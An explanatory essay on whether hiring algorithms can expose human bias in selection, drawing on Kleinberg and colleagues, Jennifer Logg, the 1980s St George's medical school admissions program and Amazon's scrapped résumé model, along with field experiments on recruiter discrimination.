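# Using algorithms to expose human bias in hiring, and changing what the model predicts

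## What the argument says and how a hiring model is built

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank or filter job applicants. Many of these tools use machine learning, which finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. If the records are an employer's own past decisions, the software can reproduce any prejudice in them, as happened at a London medical school in the 1980s and, according to press reports, at Amazon in the 2010s. A number of economists, lawyers and psychologists have concluded that this defect in the software is also evidence of the prejudice, so an employer that finds such a pattern has learnt something about its own staff.

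Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2019) illustrate their argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* with an imaginary firm. The firm is growing and has more applications than it can handle, so it builds an algorithm to rank them, trained on the people its managers hired in the past. It then notices that the algorithm mostly picks men. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a sign of implicit or explicit bias in the human-resources team. They suggest that the firm build a new algorithm to predict something "less infected by human bias", such as an objective measure of how productive workers are once hired. They think this would be more helpful than dropping the algorithm and returning to purely human hiring, as press accounts suggest Amazon did in 2018.

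The argument has three steps. First, a model built to predict whom selectors chose in the past copies their judgements, including their prejudices. Second, the model's output makes the selectors' pattern visible, because the model applies one fixed rule to every applicant, whereas the selectors made hundreds of separate judgements, each perhaps defensible on its own. Third, since the prejudice came from people, the employer should change the hiring process and what the model predicts, rather than hand the work back to the same people unaided.

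Jennifer Logg, who studies judgement at Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, published her own version of the argument in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, using the images of a mirror and a magnifying glass. She returned to the magnifying glass in 2023 in the school's *Buying and Selling*, a short magazine piece. She argues there that most biased output comes from biased input, which is often a record of decisions people made. Because an algorithm aggregates many such data points, a company can use a biased algorithm to examine the human decisions behind it. Companies that merely "scapegoat the algorithm", she argues, will go back to letting people decide alone and will learn nothing about where the bias started.

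The three corrections in Logg's 2019 article concern the input data, the rules and the predictors, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues call for predicting productivity instead of past hires. This difference matters in practice because an employer can clean up the predictors of a model that still predicts "was hired" and leave the selectors' decisions as the standard of success.

### Why not simply ask the managers

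The argument is appealing partly because bias in a human selector is hard to detect. People lie about their reasons, and often they do not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. However the experimenters put the question, their subjects denied that the others had influenced them. Field experiments can show prejudice in the aggregate. Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more calls for interview than those with African-American-sounding names. But such a result does not establish what happened in any single decision. Data from one firm may be too sparse to help, since with ten hires in five years and twenty plausibly relevant qualifications,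 there may be no two applicants similar enough to compare.

A model is easier to test than a person, because an auditor can enter the same application twice with one fact changed and see whether the score moves. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) attribute this advantage to how specific people must be when they build an algorithm. They add that current uses of algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination, and that the gain in detection depends on changes to law and regulation. In their 2019 paper, they call for one such change, a duty to store the training data and other components so that outsiders can examine them.

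The firm with ten hires in five years is too small for a statistical comparison and also too small to train a model on. Kleinberg and colleagues confine their framework to decisions that an organisation makes many times over, so using an algorithm to expose bias is an option for large employers, or for vendors that pool many clients' records.

Human judgement is not always worse than an algorithm's. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching the CV database by hand, automated matching, and the two combined. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from automated matching alone, and tended to be fairer when the recruiters deliberated more. The study does not show how recruiters would compare with a system rebuilt after a bias was found in it. In a piece for MIT Sloan, the writer of the 2025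 book *The Meritocracy Paradox* agrees that the problem is human but doubts that algorithms will solve it, because they will go on mirroring human bias until organisations have fairer ways of defining and rewarding talent.

### From a spreadsheet to a score

A hiring model is built from a table in which each row is a person. Some columns hold predictors, the facts on record when the person applied, such as education, previous jobs and test results. Another column holds the outcome variable, which the model is trained to predict. If the outcome variable is job performance, the rows can only be people the firm hired, since nobody else has a performance record (this is called the selective labels problem). If it is whether the person was hired, the rows must include rejected applicants too, because otherwise every row would have the same outcome.

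Someone has to choose that outcome variable. A manager may be content to look for "good workers", but the builder of a model needs a numerical measure of what makes a worker good. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department whose past recruits include some who are good at making arrests and others who are good at building rapport with the community. If the builder picks arrests, the model will rank highly the applicants who resemble the first group, and over the years the force will fill up with them. The builder may also combine several measures into an index, but then has to choose how much weight to give each one.

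The builder next decides which predictors to give the training procedure, leaving out those that the law forbids or that contain too much error. The rest is mostly mechanical. The procedure looks for the combination of predictors that best matches the outcome in the table. It drops handedness if left-handed and right-handed officers have performed equally well, and gives weight to a degree if officers with degrees have performed much better. The prediction for a new applicant is then roughly the average outcome of similar people in the past.

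The last step is to test the model on held-out data. The builder sets aside some of the records, trains the model on the rest, and compares its predictions with what happened in the records set aside. Without this step, a builder could keep trying variants until one happened to fit the quirks of the training data. For the same reason, Netflix gave teams in its public contest to predict film ratings one set of data and judged them on another that it kept private. A model of past hiring decisions can do well on this test and still predict job performance poorly, because the test only shows that its predictions match the selectors' decisions.

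Kleinberg and colleagues insist on separating two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The *trainer* is the procedure that builds a model from past records. The *screener* is the finished model, which scores applicants based on their details. Once the builder has chosen the outcome variable, the predictors and the training data, the screener follows more or less automatically, and the fear that it "could be doing literally anything" is misplaced. An auditor can examine the trainer through stored records of the builder's choices, and the screener through its responses to test applications.

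The scheme works better for systems that stay fixed long enough to inspect than for the newer practice of asking a general-purpose language model to judge applicants. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, warn that tools built on generative AI may favour applicants for vague qualities such as "leadership" or "fit" in ways that disadvantage some groups. An off-the-shelf language model is trained on general text, so a skew in its rankings is not evidence about the managers of the firm using it.

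### Where discrimination gets in

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination can enter only through the choice of outcome variable, the choice of predictors and the training procedure.

Their main example of choosing an outcome variable is a data-entry firm, where output looks easy to count. The firm might still measure hours at work, because an idle computer is a wasted resource. Since men and women have different demands at home, their hours may differ even when the amount of data they enter does not. An employer could choose this measure innocently or in order to keep women out. They think the greatest danger is perhaps in predicting a human judgement instead of an external measure, since any bias in the judgement is then "baked into the algorithm". Past hiring decisions are the clearest example of such a judgement. Managers' assessments and customers' ratings, both common measures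 of job performance, are others.

Predictors can cause problems by giving too little information as well as the wrong kind. An employer that records which high school applicants attended, but not how well they did there, will miss strong students from weak schools, who in the United States are disproportionately from minorities. Deleting sex or race from the data does not solve the problem, because another column may act as a proxy, standing in for the deleted one. Deletion can even make the screener less fair. Suppose that managers rate men accurately and give every woman the lowest possible rating. Without data on sex, the trainer must treat a low rating as the same signal for everyone, and the screener will underrate women. With sex as a predictor, the trainer can learn that ratings predict sales only for men, and disregard them for women.

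A firm can train its model carelessly or dishonestly. A careless firm could build a screener that happens to hurt one group, which an outsider could detect by training a better one on the same data. A firm that wanted to exclude minority workers could deliberately hire the least productive minority applicants for a while, then train the model on the resulting data.

An appendix to the paper puts the claim that these sources are exhaustive into algebra. Let *f* be applicants' true productivity and *g* the measure the builder chose. Let *r* stand for the reduced set of facts on record, *h* for the rule that would predict *g* from those facts, and *t* for the rule that the trainer actually estimates. Write D(·) for the average in the advantaged group minus the average in the disadvantaged group. The gap in scores is then

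D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

where t∘r means the rule *t* applied to the recorded facts. The first term is the real difference between the groups, which the paper calls structural disadvantage, and the brackets are the bias from the outcome variable, the predictors and the training procedure in that order. Suppose men and women are equally productive, so that D(f) is 0, but men score 4 points higher on hours at work. The recorded facts capture this only in part and would give a gap of 3, and a poorly trained screener gives 6. The sum is 0 + 4 − 1 + 3 = 6.

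The equation is always true because the terms on the right cancel. It shows an employer where to look for bias but not how much there is, because no employer has data on *f*. In a model trained on past decisions, *g* is the selectors' decision, so their prejudice is part of the first bracket. Retraining the model on productivity replaces that *g* with one the employer hopes is closer to *f*.

### What the cases have to settle

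Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from American employment law, which recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, which under the employment provisions of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code means race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens a group defined by one of these traits more than others, when the employer cannot show that the rule is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

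The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Jung and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court found a diploma requirement kept Black employees from promotion and had little to do with job performance. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) applies the same test to automated screening by asking whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these rules. A model of past decisions instead measures whom the selectors liked, which may differ from what the job requires. The doctrine is under attack, and Morenoff (2026) records that the Justice Department issued an opinion on its constitutionality in June 2026.

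In Kleinberg and colleagues' hypothetical example, a firm recognises its prejudice simply by noticing that its algorithm mostly hires men. A real employer has to check for other explanations: few women may have applied, or the men may have had more of the experience the job needs. Jung and colleagues propose comparing people with the same expected productivity, but acknowledge that productivity is known only for people who were selected. An employer that finds prejudice may still do nothing about it, or blame the software. Experiments are needed to test whether people recognise their own prejudice in such a result.

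The new outcome variable also has to be better than the old one, and Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that is awkward for their own argument. A firm trains a model to predict which applicants will sell the most. Sales are as objective a measure as any, but the model ranks white applicants higher because the firm's customers are more likely to buy from white salespeople.

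## St George's Hospital Medical School: a program that copied its admissions staff

St George's Hospital Medical School in London provides one of the earliest documented cases of a model copying prejudiced selectors. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that in the 1980s the school had about 150 places a year and around 12 applicants for each. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those interviewed. It therefore made most of its rejections at the application-form stage, which it handed over to a computer.

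### How Geoffrey Franglen built the program

Franglen was the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors. In the 1970s he began writing a program to take over the first reading of the forms, which was slow work, and he hoped it would also remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, then wrote rules that imitated them, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

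Franglen chose the rules himself and kept adjusting them until the scores matched the panel's gradings. This was not machine learning, because no automatic procedure searched the records for the best-fitting rule. But he did by hand what model training does automatically, and his outcome variable was the selectors' decisions.

In 1979 the staff and the computer both marked that year's applicants and agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time, though Lowry and Macpherson call the figure a correlation, which is not the same as a rate of agreement. The administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The trial did not test whether the applicants with good scores made better students or doctors.

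The common application form from the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA) did not ask about race, so the school used surname and place of birth as proxies for it. The program classed each person as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Race was therefore an explicit category that someone had to fill in, rather than something the software picked up through a proxy nobody had noticed.

### Four years of warnings

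Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, gave the fullest first-hand account on his blog more than thirty years later. He writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained internally that it discriminated. His line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, in the words of an internal memo, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", because Collier was known for his interest in racial questions.

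Some staff also worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and an internal review noticed that the rules took account of name and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen assured the reviewers that these rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The school kept the rules. Kleinberg and colleagues would treat the rules' origin in that data as a warning about the past decisions.

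*Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school later defended itself by saying it had no idea the program contained a racial element, and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. That is hard to reconcile with the review that IEEE Spectrum describes, or with the memo to Evans. It may still be true of many individuals, since the official inquiry found that many staff did not know what was in the program. The inquiry criticised those who did know for failing to report the bias.

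Collier had been writing to the dean to ask how the school selected its students, and in particular about a handwritten number he kept seeing on application forms. He sent four letters and received one reply, which did not answer the question. In November 1986 he happened to pass an open door while Evans was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to make the current applicant "male/Caucasian", and the score was 19. When Evans changed this to "female/non Caucasian" and kept everything else the same, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second.

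Franglen came into the room while this was going on. When Collier told him the program was illegal and must stop, he answered, "It used to be worse." The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act.

Both of them suffered for it. Collier says colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship, although he became a professor some years later and eventually received a public apology. *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (Gulliver, 2019) reports that Burke never became a professor and that his role as a consultant shrank.

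### The weights and the number of people affected

The Commission published its report in February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission found the program could take 15 points off an applicant's score for a non-European name, and took three off on average for women. In Collier's account, however, a high score meant rejection. He saw the screen and heard from the operator what the numbers meant, so his version of the direction is probably right. The size of the penalty is the same in both accounts, since the gap between 19 and 37 is 18 points, or 15 plus 3.

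Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge gives the same number but applies it to non-Caucasian applicants in a single year. Both figures are upper estimates, equal to about 3 per cent of all applicants. If the school had made offers to 70 per cent of them, as it did with the people it interviewed, about 40 of them a year would have been offered a place. The real number would probably be somewhat lower, because applicants near the cut-off might have done less well at interview than the others.

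### Was the prejudice the staff's?

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program closely matched the panel, which they took to mean that it added no prejudice of its own and only copied what the staff were already doing. Kleinberg and colleagues begin their argument with the same point, and most later accounts of St George's repeat it.

The 90 to 95 per cent agreement between the program and the panel does not prove that the panel was biased. With 2,000 applicants a year, their decisions would have differed on 100 to 200 people, and the 60 whom the program wrongly turned away could all have been among them. In that case the fault would lie in Franglen's rules and not with the panel. The school could have checked, because in 1979 it had the panel's grades for a whole year's applicants. It could have compared the grades given to men and women with similar qualifications, or to similarly qualified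 people with English and Asian names.

There is still good reason to think that the staff were biased. Franglen was tuning the rules to match the panel's decisions, and a heavy penalty that the panel did not share would have tended to make the match worse. He also said that the rules came from past admissions. Selectors elsewhere seem to have reacted to surnames too. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted than others, after allowing for education and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as a sign of direct discrimination. Assessors could see an applicant's surname on the form but not their ethnic origin,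 and the St George's program also relied on surnames. None of this shows that the St George's panel would have set the penalty as high as 15 points.

A program that accurately copies biased assessors can do more harm than the assessors themselves. When several people divide up the applications, some applicants with foreign names get an assessor who does not mind the name. Franglen wanted every applicant to face the same evaluation, and his program's evaluation penalized every applicant with a foreign name.

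### Why the school's figures looked good

St George's looked better than most in Collier and Burke's survey of 11 London medical schools, published in 1986. According to Gulliver, they took the names of students sitting their final examinations in 1982, 1983 and 1984 and sorted them into European and non-European, counting doubtful names as European and checking photographs where they could. St George's was near the top, with 12 per cent non-European names. Lowry and Macpherson compared this with 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School and found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring", because it made them wonder what the other schools were doing.

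The 12 per cent is weak evidence about the program in any case. A British medical course takes at least five years, so students who sat their finals by 1984 had entered by 1979, before the computer took over from the human panel.

Younge explains that the school's intake still looked respectable because many minority students came in through clearing, the system that fills empty places once school-leaving exam results are out. These students had the grades, and they raised the minority totals, which hid what was happening at the first screen. At St George's, 37 per cent of non-Caucasian entrants arrived through clearing, against 11 per cent of Caucasian ones. Some of this gap may not be due to bias, since McManus and colleagues found that minority applicants nationally tended to apply later and with somewhat weaker qualifications.

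This is a problem for the idea that a model's output makes the selectors' pattern visible. St George's program passed the kind of inspection that alerts Kleinberg and colleagues' imaginary firm. Collier and Evans exposed its bias by changing one input while keeping everything else fixed, and they ran this test only because Collier already suspected discrimination and had Evans there to work the keyboard.

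### Why the Commission could prove it here and not elsewhere

Once somebody looked, the written rules made the bias much easier to establish. The Commission had a rule that took points from people with non-European names and could run an application through it, so it did not need to work out what anybody had been thinking. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program.

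Researchers studying human admissions panels had to work from the results. McManus and colleagues concluded that minority applicants fared significantly worse at 12 of the 28 medical schools. Aneez Esmail, a senior lecturer in general practice at Manchester, complained in Times Higher Education that almost none of the medical schools had published information about their admissions for nearly a decade.

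When the heads of the medical schools did release data, McManus (1998) studied nearly 93,000 applications to 27 schools in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* and found that ethnic minorities were at a disadvantage at some of them. He wrote that this was "not however proof of discrimination". His records lacked predicted grades, references and personal statements, and they did not show who had been interviewed or why a school had made an offer. He thought, though, that a school with a systematic disadvantage had to show that discrimination was not the explanation. Russell and Laurance (1998) were less cautious, reporting in *The Independent* that the study had found evidence that two-thirds of the schools were guilty of racial discrimination. After ten years and tens of thousands of applications, the case against the human panels was still open to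 dispute, whereas Collier had needed only one form and a few minutes to make the case against the program.

The program was easier to test because Franglen had written the rules by hand, race was one of the questions on the screen, and the operator knew what the score meant. If the program had used surname and birthplace instead of asking for race, a tester would have had to guess which details to change.

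### What the school and the Commission changed

The Commission decided not to serve the school with a non-discrimination notice, a formal order it had the power to make. A minister told Parliament on 29 February 1988 that the school had accepted the allegations of bias as proven and revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school tried to trace people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down, a small number next to the estimate of up to 60 affected each year. In its *Anti Racism Statement of Commitment* (2021), St George's, University of London acknowledged that it had been "actively discriminating on the basis of race" as late as the 1980s.

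Most of the Commission's recommendations were about people. It said that all staff who take part in a selection process that uses a computer program are responsible for finding out what the program contains. They should be trained in the risk of discrimination, and no one person should have sole charge of any stage. These rules fairly directly address what went wrong at St George's, where the program's author was also the person who vouched for it.

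The Commission also wanted the UCCA form to ask about racial origin. Without that question, nobody knew what share of applicants came from minorities, so the share among students meant very little. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that minority applicants should have to identify themselves on the form to be protected. According to Younge, the admissions bodies began recording ethnic origin in 1990 at the Commission's request. McManus's study of 1996 and 1997 depended on such data.

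The school scrapped the program, a step Kleinberg and colleagues advise against, although it did bring in new measures that satisfied the Commission. Because the rules were written by hand, the school could easily have removed the penalties for race and sex, but the remaining rules would still have copied the panel's idea of a good applicant. To predict how well students would do on the course instead, the school would have needed results for people its first screen had rejected. It may have had some, because many students had come through clearing without an earlier offer, and the school could have compared their examination marks with those of the students it had picked itself.

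## Amazon's résumé model and the decision to scrap it

Unlike St George's, which dropped its program after a public inquiry, Amazon dropped its hiring model in private. Outsiders learned of it more than a year later from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people who knew the project. Logg and other commentators have had little else to go on, so it matters exactly what those people told Dastin.

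### What the team built

Amazon set up the team in 2014 at its engineering hub in Edinburgh, where it grew to around a dozen people. They wanted software that could crawl the web, spot people worth recruiting and rate them from one to five stars. One source said Amazon wanted an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the top five, whom the company would then hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received those résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

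By 2015 the company knew that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing various kinds of code. This is to be expected, since common skills do little to distinguish applicants. The models favored verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

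Amazon edited the models to treat these terms as neutral, but the sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon scrapped the project only partly because of bias. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, the results were close to random, and executives lost hope. Amazon is therefore an awkward example of the mistake that Logg and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against. Logg describes companies that scrap an algorithm because of a public backlash, but Amazon ended this project well over a year before the public knew it existed. An employer also has good reason to drop a model that cannot find qualified people, whatever it thinks of its recruiters.

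According to Dastin's sources, Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. In an earlier edition of the story, which Arab News (2018) carried under the same title, the company declined to comment on the engine. Both accounts can be true if looking at a ranking does not count as evaluating candidates, but neither includes the number of real applicants the tool affected.

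### What the models were trained to predict

How much the case reveals about Amazon's recruiters depends on what the models were trained to predict. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, writes that the 500 models looked for cues to success, "defined as whether someone was hired at the company". If so, they predicted Amazon's past hiring decisions. She concludes that their output let Amazon pinpoint bias in its earlier hiring, and that managers had probably responded to confident verbs without realising it.

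Her article links to the Reuters report, but Dastin did not write this. He wrote that the models learnt by "observing patterns in resumes submitted to the company". Submitted résumés come from everyone who applied, and he did not name an outcome variable or mention whether the training data recorded who got the job. Logg may still be right, because hiring records are the obvious thing for such a team to use, but this is her inference.

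Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, understood the same report differently. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman (2018) wrote that Amazon fed the software the résumés of its existing engineers, who were overwhelmingly male, and that the software looked for others like them. She argued that such a program is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the workforce. Her version also goes beyond Dastin's text, since he wrote about applicants rather than employees.

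Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 men and 200 women applied over the ten years, and that recruiters hired exactly one in ten of each. One woman in five has the word "women's" on her résumé, and no man does. A model of past decisions compares the people who got jobs with those who did not. Of the 40 applicants with the word, four got jobs, which is 10 per cent, the same as for everyone else, so the word does not help the model predict who was hired.

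Suppose instead that the team built a model to find people on the web who resembled its past applicants. If half the people on the web are women, the word "women's" appears on 10 per cent of the résumés there, but on only 4 per cent of those in Amazon's files. The model therefore treats the word as a sign that a person is unlike Amazon's usual applicants and lowers their score, even though the recruiters in this example treated men and women identically.

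A model of past decisions thus learns to prefer men only if women were hired at a lower rate than men, or at least appeared to be in the data. A shortage of women in the records is not enough. Dastin's explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, fits a matching model better. On that reading, the skew is evidence about who applied to Amazon, which depends on who studies computing, where the firm advertises and its reputation among women. On Goodman's reading, the skew reflects both who applied and whom Amazon selected, because its staff are the applicants it hired.

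Even if Logg is right about the outcome variable, a lower hiring rate for women does not prove prejudice, since recruiters may have seen qualifications that the data did not record. Chance may also have played a part. With 50,000 terms, a procedure that wrongly picked out one irrelevant term in twenty would pick out 2,500 of them in every model, and a model full of such accidents would produce results "almost at random". The terms that Dastin reported all worked against women, which is some evidence against chance. But these were the examples that insiders remembered and thought worth telling a journalist, and the other women's colleges may have scored no worse than average.

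To settle most of these questions, Amazon would need to disclose what the models predicted and how well they did on held-out records. It would also need to compare the hiring rates of men and women with similar qualifications who applied for the same posts, and check whether résumés with the word "women's" led to a job less often than otherwise similar ones. It has published none of this. People who would not give their names disclosed the failure, and the company declined to discuss the tool's difficulties, though Logg writes that Amazon luckily "shared" its failure.

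The model built from Amazon's files was skewed against women, and the engineers could see this by examining it. It is unclear whether the skew reflected prejudice among Amazon's recruiters. The St George's case is better evidence on whether a model can reveal human prejudice, because its outcome variable is known.

### Why deleting the words does not work

Logg suggests two uses for a discovery like Amazon's. The firm can redact gendered words that carry no other information before recruiters read the résumés, and programmers can adjust the model statistically so it does not use those words as cues. Amazon's engineers tried something close to the second.

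Deleting the word "women's" has the same problem as deleting a column for sex, because the proxies remain. If the outcome variable favours men, training will give weight to other terms associated with being a woman, such as the name of a college, a sport or a professional society. Each is a weaker clue than the deleted word, but a model with 50,000 terms can combine many of them, and together they may restore most of the penalty. Logg's checklist includes removing such proxies, but a builder who looks for them one at a time will not know when they have all been found.

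Recent experiments with résumés written by language models suggest that deleting direct references to gender can leave other clues to it. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed the direct references, a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, still identified the intended gender 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The candidates were fictitious, so the figure reflects what language models associate with men and women, and real people's résumés may reveal more or less about gender.

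In that study, the average gap in screening scores between women and men across all the occupations was near zero, but women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a summary from Spain's science media centre, adds that the biases build up from the writing of the résumé to the screening. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish her résumé may therefore add signals of her sex that she did not choose and that no employer's list of forbidden words covers.

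The words people expect to reveal a candidate's sex don't always do so. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026), a study of German résumés written by language models, counted "agentic" words, which suggest ambition or assertiveness, and "communal" words, which suggest warmth or cooperation. Recruitment research has often linked agentic words with men and communal words with women, but the study found no broad difference between male and female résumés in either count, or in length. Removing verbs like "executed" from these résumés would therefore do little to hide a candidate's sex, which other details could still reveal.

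Redaction may help more when a person reads the résumé, because a recruiter will not compare thousands of résumés to learn which phrases women use.

### What the recruiters do without a model

After Amazon ended the project, its recruiters continued to choose the candidates. Dastin's sources gave no figures on how those recruiters rated men and women, so the best guide is field experiments on recruiters elsewhere.

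The best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal*, found the 50 per cent gap in callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each pair. The callback rate was 9.65 per cent for white names and 6.45 per cent for Black names, a difference about equal to the effect of eight extra years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. The researchers counted callbacks, so they could not determine how many jobs or how much pay applicants would lose because of the gap.

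They found a much smaller gap between the sexes. Women applying for sales jobs received slightly more callbacks than men, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger experiment. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Because they applied to as many as 125 jobs at each firm, in different counties, they could measure each company's behaviour. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the rate for Black applicants. The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), the same researchers graded and named 97 of the employers. According to Michigan Public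 (2024), the worst firms called back white applicants about 24 per cent more often than Black ones.

Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some firms favoured men and others women, and these preferences varied more from firm to firm than the racial gaps did. Even with this much data, Kline and colleagues could not keep the risk of false accusations low and still name any company that discriminated against women, though they could name one, a clothing retailer, that discriminated against men.

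They also noticed that racial and gender gaps were much smaller at firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. This is a correlation, and such firms may differ in other ways. But it suggests that an employer can reduce bias by reorganising its recruiters. People overlook this option when they compare only a repaired algorithm with the old way of hiring.

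In the newest large study, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, around the time that Amazon was giving up on its tool. In management occupations, Black men, Black women, Hispanic men and white women each received 18 to 28 per cent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men. The gap for Black men was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 in office and administrative support.

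Braun and colleagues think the difference comes from how much an employer has to rely on judgement. A test or a licence is easier to verify than fitness to lead people. They tested this by randomly giving some applicants an internship in sales or a set of programming and data skills. In jobs with checkable requirements, these credentials reduced the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points, more than enough to close it. In jobs that rested on judgement, they had no effect on the gap. The credentials were assigned at random but the kind of job was not, so the difference between the two kinds of job could have other causes.

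These results support Logg's warning that going back to human judgement means going back to bias, most clearly for race and for jobs with vague criteria. They support the claim about Amazon less strongly. The newest study found a penalty for women applying for management jobs, but the earlier two found no average penalty for women, and none of the studies measured what happened to female software engineers in Amazon's own recruiting.

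### One error for everyone

Critics of hiring software generally accept that recruiters are biased. They object that software repeats a mistake on every applicant, as it did at St George's, and the objection applies across firms as well as within them. In the study by Kline and colleagues, a Black applicant whom one of the worst companies ignores has a better chance at the next company. That chance would shrink if all the companies used the same screener. In her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer work bagging groceries. Every shop he tried used the same personality test and turned him down. Logg concedes that an algorithm will magnify any bias in its input data.

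On the other hand, a mistake that a model makes every time is easy to find. Amazon's engineers noticed theirs about a year after the project began, whereas the three economists needed tens of thousands of fictitious applications to identify 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants. The economists also found that the outside software behind the firms' hiring websites explained little of the variation in gaps between firms, and concluded that screening algorithms were probably not the cause. But even an easily found mistake can go unnoticed if nobody checks for it, as happened at St George's.

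Recruiters may also defer to a score, even unintentionally, which would make keeping a person in charge a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a tool returns five names out of 100, a recruiter can weigh those five carefully and never read the other 95. Amazon's recruiters reportedly did not rely on the rankings alone, but that leaves unclear how often they looked beyond the top of the list.

Logg worries about the opposite mistake, ignoring an algorithm's advice. In research with Julia Minson and Don Moore, she found that experts who did so made less accurate predictions than lay people who were willing to follow the advice. How much people should defer to an algorithm depends on the quality of its advice, and a recruiter who ignored Amazon's nearly random ratings would have lost nothing.

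One of Dastin's sources said in 2018 that a new Amazon team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022) describes a leaked internal paper from 2021 about a later system, Automated Applicant Evaluation, which looked for applicants whose résumés resembled those of high-performing employees. This is the matching Goodman described, except that applicants were compared with a more select group, and it could have the same defect if most of the high performers were men. According to the internal paper, the system was about as precise as the manual process and showed no "adverse impact", the American term for a markedly lower pass rate in a protected group.

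In an undated account of its hiring tools, Amazon says that for some roles machine learning moves candidates forward without a recruiter's review, and that recruiters read everyone else's résumés. Under that arrangement the software cannot reject anyone on its own, though a skewed model could still give men an advantage when interview places are limited. Amazon says it monitors the results by gender and race, but the account doesn't include those figures.

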